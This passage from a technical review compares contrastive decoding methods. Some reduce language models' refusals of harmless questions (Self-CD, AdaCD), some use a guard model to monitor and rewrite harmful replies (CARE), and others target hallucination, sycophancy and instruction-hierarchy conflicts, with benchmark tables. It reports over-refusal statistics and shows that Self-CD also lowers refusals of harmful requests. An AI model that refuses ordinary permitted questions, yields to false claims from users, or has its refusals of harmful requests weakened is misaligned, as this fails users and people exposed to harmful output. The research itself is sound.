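The same arithmetic can make a model refuse less. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why models refuse questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. They estimated that a harmful word influences a model's judgement of a question's safety about as much in harmless questions as in harmful ones. A system prompt that stressed safety increased this influence.

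Their method, Self-Contrastive Decoding (Self-CD), treats the safety prompt as the disturbing instruction. Here z is a token's score with no system prompt and z' is its score with the safety prompt. Self-CD starts from z' and subtracts 2.5 times the difference that the safety prompt makes:

z' − 2.5(z' − z) = z + 1.5(z − z')

The right-hand side is the added difference at a strength of 1.5. Subtracting the prompt's effect once would give the scores of a model with no system prompt, and Self-CD subtracts more than that.

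Suppose that for a harmless request, "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 3.0 points with the safety prompt and by 1.0 without it. Self-CD puts "Sure" ahead by 2.0, so the model answers. For a clearly harmful request, "Sorry" might lead by 8.0 with the prompt and 7.0 without it. Self-CD would still leave "Sorry" ahead by 5.5, so the model would refuse. But if a harmful request produced the first pair of scores, the model would answer it too. The method is therefore safest for models that strongly favor refusing harmful requests even without a safety prompt.

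Shi and colleagues tested eight models on XSTest's harmless questions. The table gives the percentage that five of them refused, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Safety prompt | No system prompt | Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54.4 | 38.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 59.6 | 39.6 | 9.6 |
| InternLM-7B | 44.8 | 39.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

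For Mistral and Vicuna, simply deleting the safety prompt produced most of the reduction in refusals, without a second pass. The contrast contributed much more for Llama 2 and InternLM, which refused many harmless questions even without the prompt.

The strength of 2.5 gave the fewest refusals on these same questions, so the results may slightly overstate the benefit. Shi and colleagues also built OKTest, a set of 300 harmless questions containing words that sound harmful. Self-CD lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals on OKTest from 45.7% to 15.3%, but simply deleting the safety prompt lowered them to 22.3%.

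### What happens to harmful requests

Shi and colleagues compared pairs of replies to harmful questions and found Self-CD's replies nearly as harmless as the original model's. Later tests counted refusals and found a larger drop in harmlessness. In *SCANS*, Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024) wrote their own version of Self-CD and tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Qi and colleagues ran Self-CD on three newer models, including Qwen3-8B from 2025. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, with harmless requests taken from XSTest and harmful ones from AdvBench.

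| Model | Harmless, normal | Harmless, Self-CD | Harmful, normal | Harmful, Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58.0 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 34.4 | 29.6 | 99.8 | 98.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 20.8 | 10.0 | 97.4 | 89.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.8 | 8.4 | 99.8 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.2 | 2.0 | 98.9 | 91.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 99.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 | 2.8 | 99.8 | 93.7 |

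Self-CD reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests on every model. For the three newer models, refusals of harmful requests fell by about as much as refusals of harmless ones, or more. Vicuna-7B did worse still on another set of 100 harmful questions, where its refusals fell from 76% to 56%. In Cao and colleagues' tests, both Vicuna models also refused more of the OKTest questions with Self-CD, the opposite of what Shi and colleagues found.

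The average helpfulness of replies to general requests, as rated by GPT-4, also fell, from 4.75 to 3.63, across Qi and colleagues' three models. Self-CD took about twice as long to generate each token.

### Choosing a direction for each request

ROSE pushes every request towards refusal, and Self-CD towards an answer. Qi and colleagues' Adaptive Contrastive Decoding (AdaCD) chooses between the two. It runs the model once with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and once with no system prompt, and treats the difference between the two passes as a refusal signal.

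AdaCD adds this signal if the top token is the same with and without the refusal prompt and the model is nearly as confident without the prompt as with it. Otherwise, it subtracts the signal. The idea is that a model refuses a truly harmful request even without the prompt, so the two passes agree. They are more likely to differ on a harmless request that looks harmful.

Qi and colleagues also tested fixed versions that always add or always subtract the signal. The table gives the average percentage of requests that the three newer models refused on three sets of harmless questions and three of harmful ones.

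| Method | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 29.5 | 99.5 |
| Always add the refusal signal | 48.0 | 99.9 |
| Always subtract it | 14.8 | 97.5 |
| AdaCD | 19.2 | 99.6 |

Always adding the signal improved results on harmful requests by less than half a point, but raised refusals of harmless ones by more than 18 points. ROSE might have a smaller effect, because its safe prompt is less extreme than "Please refuse to answer me!" But these models already refuse almost all the harmful requests in the tests, so any general push towards refusal can improve safety only slightly and could cause many more refusals of harmless requests.

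AdaCD added only 2% to 5% to generation time because it contrasts just the first few tokens of a reply. Its helpfulness rating was 4.78, about the same as without contrast.

*Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar choice for questions about images. The method contrasts the picture with a noisy copy, then uses another model's safety verdict to raise or lower the scores of refusal words.

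### Intervening only when a reply turns harmful

Hu and colleagues argue in *CARE* that applying contrast to every token forces a severe trade-off between safety and quality. Their evidence is the test in which the quality of safe replies fell almost to zero as the contrast strength rose to 1.

Hu and colleagues used ROSE's harmful prompt but gave it to a second, uncensored model, whereas ROSE uses one model and a strength of 0.5 for written replies. They also sampled without a plausibility constraint to remove absurd tokens at the higher strengths. Their experiment therefore wasn't a test of ROSE, and these choices could explain much of the collapse. However, the MT-Bench results show that ROSE's own form of contrast can lower quality too.

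CARE intervenes only when it detects harmful content. It holds back the latest 40 tokens of a reply from the user, and every 20 tokens a separate guard model checks the whole reply. If the guard model finds harmful content, CARE deletes the held-back tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and generates that stretch again, up to five times.

The rewriting can use contrast or any other method. Hu and colleagues prefer to have the model criticise what it has just written, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism becomes part of the reply and steers what follows. The table compares the options on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the model's reply better than its own.

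| Method | Harmful replies | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast on every token, λ = 1 | 6.55 | 0.01 |
| Rewriting with ordinary sampling | 10.06 | 58.34 |
| Rewriting with contrast, λ = 0.5 | 9.17 | 57.70 |
| Rewriting with contrast, λ = 1 | 4.57 | 49.63 |
| Rewriting with self-criticism | 4.53 | 55.95 |

Using the contrast only on replies the guard model had flagged kept most of the quality and made the replies safer than constant contrast did. At a strength of 0.5, though, the contrast reduced harmful replies by less than a point compared with sampling again. Self-criticism was as safe as the strongest contrast and gave better replies.

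The same guard model both triggered the rewriting and judged the final replies, which favours CARE. A harmful reply that the guard missed would escape correction and also count as harmless. The guard had 13 billion parameters and the model it monitored had 7 billion, so avoiding constant contrast doesn't necessarily save computation. If all five rewriting attempts fail, the software continues with the reply anyway. Hu and colleagues suggest that a later version could refuse instead.

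## What did later methods change, and how do the originals score in their tests?

Later methods mostly keep the subtraction but change what they subtract or when they apply it. Several of the papers that introduced them also tested ICD for comparison. In those tests, ICD usually beats ordinary sampling on yes-or-no questions about images, but most of the advantage disappears under greedy decoding. On MiniGPT-4, one of the two main models in ICD's original tests, the advantage becomes a loss of more than five points.

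### Disturbing the image inside the model

Huo and colleagues objected to ICD and VCD because a fixed prefix or fixed noise is unrelated to the mistake the model is about to make. The prefix also barely affected yes-or-no answers in their tests. With the prefix and no contrast, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 88.2% on MSCOCO's random questions and 79.1% on the adversarial ones, compared with 88.8% and 79.3% normally.

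Huo and colleagues presented their own method, Self-Introspective Decoding (SID), at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. SID creates the disturbance inside the model. LLaVA-1.5 turns a picture into 576 image tokens, and its language model has 32 layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, each of which computes how much weight to give each earlier token in predicting the next one. After the third layer, SID averages these weights for every image token, keeps the 10% of tokens with the lowest averages (about 58), and drops the rest. The remaining layers of the disturbed pass receive only those 58 image tokens. SID adds the difference between the two passes at a strength of 1.

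The tokens SID keeps depend on the question and on the reply so far. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, the model attends to the cup, so SID keeps tokens from the background. In a caption, the selection changes with every new word.

The parts of a picture that get little attention do seem to be uninformative. LLaVA still scored 85.6% on the random questions with only the 100 most-attended image tokens, but 55.3%, little better than guessing, with only the 100 least-attended ones. SID keeps a few image tokens because removing the whole image led to what Huo and colleagues call aimless hallucinations, which have little to do with the scene.

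They also tried keeping other tokens in the disturbed pass. The table gives LLaVA's results with greedy decoding.

| Image tokens in the disturbed pass | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 88.8 | 79.3 | 49.6 |
| Most-attended | 87.0 | 76.5 | 57.9 |
| Chosen at random | 88.4 | 80.9 | 48.6 |
| Least-attended (SID) | 89.3 | 83.3 | 44.2 |

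Keeping random tokens produced 1.6 of the 4.0 points that SID gained on the adversarial questions, but less than a fifth of its improvement on captions, so the choice of tokens matters, at least in these tests. On all four models that Huo and colleagues tried, SID raised accuracy with greedy decoding on adversarial questions by 2.0 to 4.1 points and lowered the share of captions with an invented object by 2.3 to 12.3 points.

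POPE's random and adversarial versions contain the same yes-or-no questions about present objects. Greedy decoding should answer the same question the same way each time, so LLaVA should confirm the same share of present objects in both versions. The published accuracy and F1 imply shares of 87% and 88% without contrast, but 91% and 79% with SID and 90% and 86% with ICD. Some of these figures must be wrong, or the test conditions differed. Later critiques by Yin and colleagues and by Bendre and colleagues found much smaller gains from SID under greedy decoding, and some losses.

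### Comparing attention under two instructions

SID assumes that the tokens with the least attention are the ones to subtract. Other methods subtract those with unusually high attention, on the theory that the model is fixating on them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Aligned Visual Attention for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, point out that a heavily attended token may show exactly what the user asked about. (This is another group, not the developers of contrastive decoding or of POPE.)

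Their method, IAVA, uses a second instruction to tell the two cases apart. It records the model's attention to each image token under a general instruction, "Describe the content of the image", and again under the user's question. A token counts as irrelevant if it got above-average attention under the general instruction and much less under the question. On LLaVA-1.5, the drop has to be among roughly the largest half. Suppose a picture shows a large dog in the middle and a lamp at the left edge, and the question is about the leftmost object. The dog gets attention under the general instruction but loses it under the question, so IAVA would count the dog's tokens as irrelevant.

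The disturbed pass then receives the question and an image with everything masked except the irrelevant tokens. Neither instruction is a disturbing instruction, since the general one is used only to find where the model attends by default.

On POPE's random questions, IAVA raised LLaVA-1.5 from 84.5% to 88.0% and InstructBLIP from 82.3% to 86.9%. On the adversarial questions, LLaVA gained only 1.1 points and InstructBLIP gained 4.8. The researchers don't specify how the baseline chose its tokens, but they fixed a random seed, which suggests it sampled them. Huo and colleagues used greedy decoding alone and got 88.8% from LLaVA on random questions, averaged over three image collections. IAVA's gain on LLaVA may therefore come largely from reducing the randomness in its answers.

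Careful selection also didn't always beat removing the picture altogether. On TextVQA, the questions about writing in images, IAVA raised LLaVA's score from 43.5% to 50.4%, but M3ID, whose disturbed pass gets only the text, reached 51.6%. With InstructBLIP, IAVA scored higher, at 28.8% against M3ID's 27.2%.

### When the user's prompt is the misleading one

ID, ROSE and ICD start from a sound prompt and supply a bad one, but sometimes the user's own prompt is the problem. In *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied models that go along with a false claim in the prompt. They call this a fawning hallucination; other researchers usually call it sycophancy.

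Their method reverses the usual roles. The model first rewrites the user's leading prompt as a neutral question. The neutral question goes into the normal pass, and the original prompt goes into the disturbed pass. The method adds the difference at a strength of 1 and sets β to 0.2.

The main task was to classify 2,000 IMDB film reviews and 2,000 Yelp reviews as positive or negative. One kind of leading prompt added a wrong opinion, such as "I'm pretty sure it's positive". The other attributed invented details to the review and asked whether they supported the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on the film reviews for the oldest and the largest of the six models.

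| Model | Leading prompt | Plain question | Leading prompt, no contrast | With contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong opinion | 93.30 | 35.95 | 91.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | Invented detail | 93.30 | 44.20 | 61.75 |
| Llama-3-70B | Wrong opinion | 94.85 | 94.15 | 94.75 |
| Llama-3-70B | Invented detail | 94.85 | 87.30 | 85.60 |

The small model was easy to mislead. The method undid most of the damage from a wrong opinion but much less from invented details, and it made the large model slightly worse.

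Nearly all the benefit seems to come from rewriting the prompt. In the one comparison that separates the two steps, Llama-2-7B scored 57.10% on the Yelp reviews when the prompt contained invented details. The neutral prompt alone raised this to 75.55%, and the contrast, which takes a second pass, added about 1 point more, bringing it to 76.65%. With the neutral prompt, the model still scored far below the 97.25% it reached on the plain question, so the rewriting probably left some of the invented details in place.

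The contrast looks better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Mistral-7B gave the best answer its highest score on 52.1% of the questions when asked normally, 40.1% when the prompt contained a false answer, and 57.5% with the full method. The method could improve on the normal results because the false answer in the prompt made the model favour an answer that the researchers already knew was wrong.

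The researchers tested only misleading prompts, but a user's opinion can also be right. Suppose "positive" leads by 1.0 points with the neutral question, and by 3.0 when the user correctly says the review is positive. Adding the difference at a strength of 1 changes the lead to 1.0 + (1.0 − 3.0) = −1.0, so the model wrongly answers "negative". Because the method subtracts the effect of the user's opinion whether or not that opinion is right, it also needs to be tested on users who are correct.

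### Intervening when instructions conflict

Two of the safety methods, AdaCD and CARE, decide during a reply how or whether to intervene. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for conflicting instructions. It ranks the system prompt first, followed by the user, the model's earlier replies and outside data. In one example, the system prompt called for two paragraphs in capital letters, the user asked for a single paragraph in lower case, and Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the user.

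At each step, IHDec estimates how much each source influences the next token. It removes that source's text from what the model can see and measures how far the probabilities move. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all tokens. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and about 0.69 if they have no token in common. If removing the user's text shifts "yes" and "no" from 90% and 10% to 50% and 50%, for example, the divergence is about 0.10.

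IHDec intervenes when a lower-ranked source has more influence than a higher-ranked one. If the user's text outweighs the system prompt, for example, IHDec takes the log probabilities the model gives without the user's text, subtracts those it gives without the system prompt, and adds the result to the normal logits. The subtracted pass is the same conversation with the system prompt missing, much like the null version of ID, so it contains no invented bad instruction.

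IHDec rescales the whole list of differences to a fixed length, then multiplies it by a factor that starts at 1,300 and falls by 3% with each token of the reply. Llama-3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a typical logit moves by about 3.6 points at first and by half as much after about 23 tokens. Unlike in ordinary contrast, the adjustment doesn't shrink when the passes nearly agree, so it is more important to leave the contrast off when nothing is wrong. The rescaling still helps, because without it the share of non-English replies in long conversations with conflicts rose from 3.7% to 26.5%.

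Liu and colleagues tested the decision rule on IHEval, which checks whether replies follow formatting rules in the system prompt. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average scores.

| Contrast | No conflict, one turn | No conflict, several turns | Conflict, one turn | Conflict, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 31.2 |
| At every token | 75.8 | 66.4 | 56.4 | 34.1 |
| At random, half the time | 73.7 | 60.0 | 36.7 | 25.0 |
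| When influence is out of order | 73.5 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 50.7 |

The rule made a large difference in long conversations with conflicts. Constant contrast did better on single-turn conflicts, but its replies often followed the format while drifting off the subject.

It is less clear that timing explains the result. The rule triggered the contrast almost constantly in long conversations with conflicts (86% to 99% of the time), and 56% to 78% of the time when the instructions didn't conflict. The rule also selects whose text to remove, a choice that constant contrast has to make even when no source is out of order. Better selection may account for much of the gain.

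A clearer prompt sometimes did nearly as well as IHDec. IHDec raised Qwen3-8B's average score over one-turn and longer conflicts from 26.8 to 42.8. A system prompt that spelled out the ranking raised it to 38.2, and a rival method that trains the model raised it to 49.7. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same prompt lowered the score from 23.2 to 14.5, while IHDec raised it to 51.4.

Performance on ordinary requests declined. Without conflicts, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 85.2 to 80.4. In tests of resistance to instructions hidden in other text, Llama's score rose from 29.2 to 53.8 under attack but fell from 62.3 to 54.3 when the extra text was harmless. GPT-4o's ratings of general conversation fell less, from 9.29 to 9.21 out of 10.

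### ICD as a baseline in other groups' tests

*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (Fieback, Balar and colleagues, 2025) tests InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 under greedy decoding, with and without ICD, a comparison that ICD's developers had left out. The table puts its results beside those of Huo and colleagues. POPE scores are percentage accuracy. Caption scores are the percentage of captions with an invented object, so lower is better.

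| Tested by | Model | Task | Sampling | Sampling with ICD | Greedy | Greedy with ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieback and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | POPE, MSCOCO popular | 82.5 | 85.7 | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| Fieback and colleagues | InstructBLIP | POPE, MSCOCO popular | 74.5 | 79.8 | 82.4 | 81.9 |
| Fieback and colleagues | MiniGPT-4 | POPE, MSCOCO popular | 45.4 | 52.6 | 71.2 | 65.8 |
| Huo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | POPE, all versions | 80.3 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
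| Huo and colleagues | InstructBLIP | POPE, all versions | – | – | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Huo and colleagues | Shikra | POPE, all versions | 78.3 | 78.5 | 80.4 | 79.8 |
| Huo and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT | POPE, all versions | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Huo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | MME score | 1,471.5 | 1,479.7 | 1,510.8 | 1,473.2 |
| Huo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Captions | 51.3 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
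| Huo and colleagues | InstructBLIP | Captions | 51.0 | 48.3 | 54.6 | 46.3 |
| Fieback and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Captions | 55.0 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Fieback and colleagues | InstructBLIP | Captions | 30.8 | 37.8 | – | – |
| Fieback and colleagues | MiniGPT-4 | Captions | 27.5 | 28.2 | – | – |

Some later papers reuse ICD's published results as baselines. Huo and colleagues' sampled ICD scores for InstructBLIP are averages of the original paper's figures, so the table omits them. *NoLan* (2026) also repeats the original paper's MSCOCO scores for InstructBLIP unchanged. This reuse makes ICD's results look more widely replicated than they are. *Beyond Logits* reports an object-level caption score of 15.5% for ICD on LLaVA-1.5, between VCD's 16.2% and SID's 14.1%, but gives no normal decoding score for comparison.

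On yes-or-no questions, ICD's benefit depends on how random the baseline is. Fieback and colleagues also tested sampling with top-p at 0.9, which leaves out the least likely tokens. With ICD, InstructBLIP gained 5.3 points under unrestricted sampling and 1.8 under top-p sampling, but lost 0.5 under greedy decoding. MiniGPT-4 gained 7.2 points under unrestricted sampling and 4.1 under top-p sampling, but lost 5.4 under greedy decoding. This fits the earlier evidence that ICD mostly makes answers less random. Greedy decoding alone raised MiniGPT-4's score by almost 26 points.

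Fieback and colleagues had a reason to want ICD to score worse, because they were promoting their own method, which replaces the disturbed pass with a small trained detector that estimates whether each token is a hallucination. But their method's large gains also shrank with greedy decoding, where it added 0.9 points on InstructBLIP but lost 0.1 on LLaVA and 11.0 on MiniGPT-4.

Under greedy decoding, ICD barely changed InstructBLIP's accuracy but changed the kind of errors it made. The published scores imply that the share of absent objects the model accepted fell from about 23% to 14%, while the share of present objects it confirmed fell from 88% to 78% on the same questions. ICD therefore reduced hallucination on this model, but the additional real objects the model missed slightly outnumbered the absent ones it stopped accepting. On MiniGPT-4, ICD increased hallucination, raising the share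 of absent objects accepted from about 37% to 50%.

A later test with sampling also found that ICD improves MME scores. Over five runs with top-p at 0.9, ICD raised InstructBLIP's total on existence, count, position and colour from 418 to 490, and MiniGPT-4's from 155 to 231. The original gains were 88 and 80 points. Neither test included greedy decoding. Huo and colleagues included it in their tests of LLaVA-1.5, where ICD scored 8 points higher on MME than sampling but 38 points lower than greedy decoding. On MMBench, another general test of vision-language models, ICD scored 63.0, compared with 64.4 for greedy decoding.

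Results for captions are more mixed. Both groups found that ICD helped LLaVA-1.5, but their results for InstructBLIP conflict. In Huo and colleagues' tests, 51% of the baseline captions contained an invented object, compared with 31% in Fieback and colleagues' tests, so Fieback and colleagues' captions were probably shorter. ICD may improve long captions but worsen short ones.

Fieback and colleagues also measured what the captions left out, using AMBER, a set of images labelled with 337 kinds of object. With ICD, the share of InstructBLIP's captions that contained an invented object fell from 39.4% to 35.7%, but the share of the labelled objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 51.6% to 49.0%. Both measures also fell for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, so part of the improvement comes from describing less of the picture.

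### Measured time and memory

The second pass doesn't always double the running time. The table gives the seconds taken per yes-or-no question or caption in Fieback and colleagues' tests on a single A100 graphics processor.

| Model and task | Normal | ICD | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| InstructBLIP, question | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, question | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
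| LLaVA-1.5, caption | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| InstructBLIP, caption | 3.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, caption | 10.1 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

ICD took 1.2 to 2 times as long as normal decoding and was usually faster than VCD. Differences in caption length may also affect the captioning times.

Huo and colleagues timed LLaVA-1.5 on a full set of adversarial questions, using an older V100 processor. Normal decoding took 494 seconds, VCD 904 and ICD 974. SID was faster than VCD and ICD, at 668 seconds, because most layers of its disturbed pass process only a tenth of the image tokens. Peak memory rose from 15.7 gigabytes to 16.8 with ICD and to just under 15.8 with SID.

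IHDec runs three to five versions of the prompt at every step, and Liu and colleagues measured about four times the normal amount of computation. The processor handles the versions in parallel, so each token took only 1.6 to 2.1 times as long on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Memory use rose by 2% to 6%.
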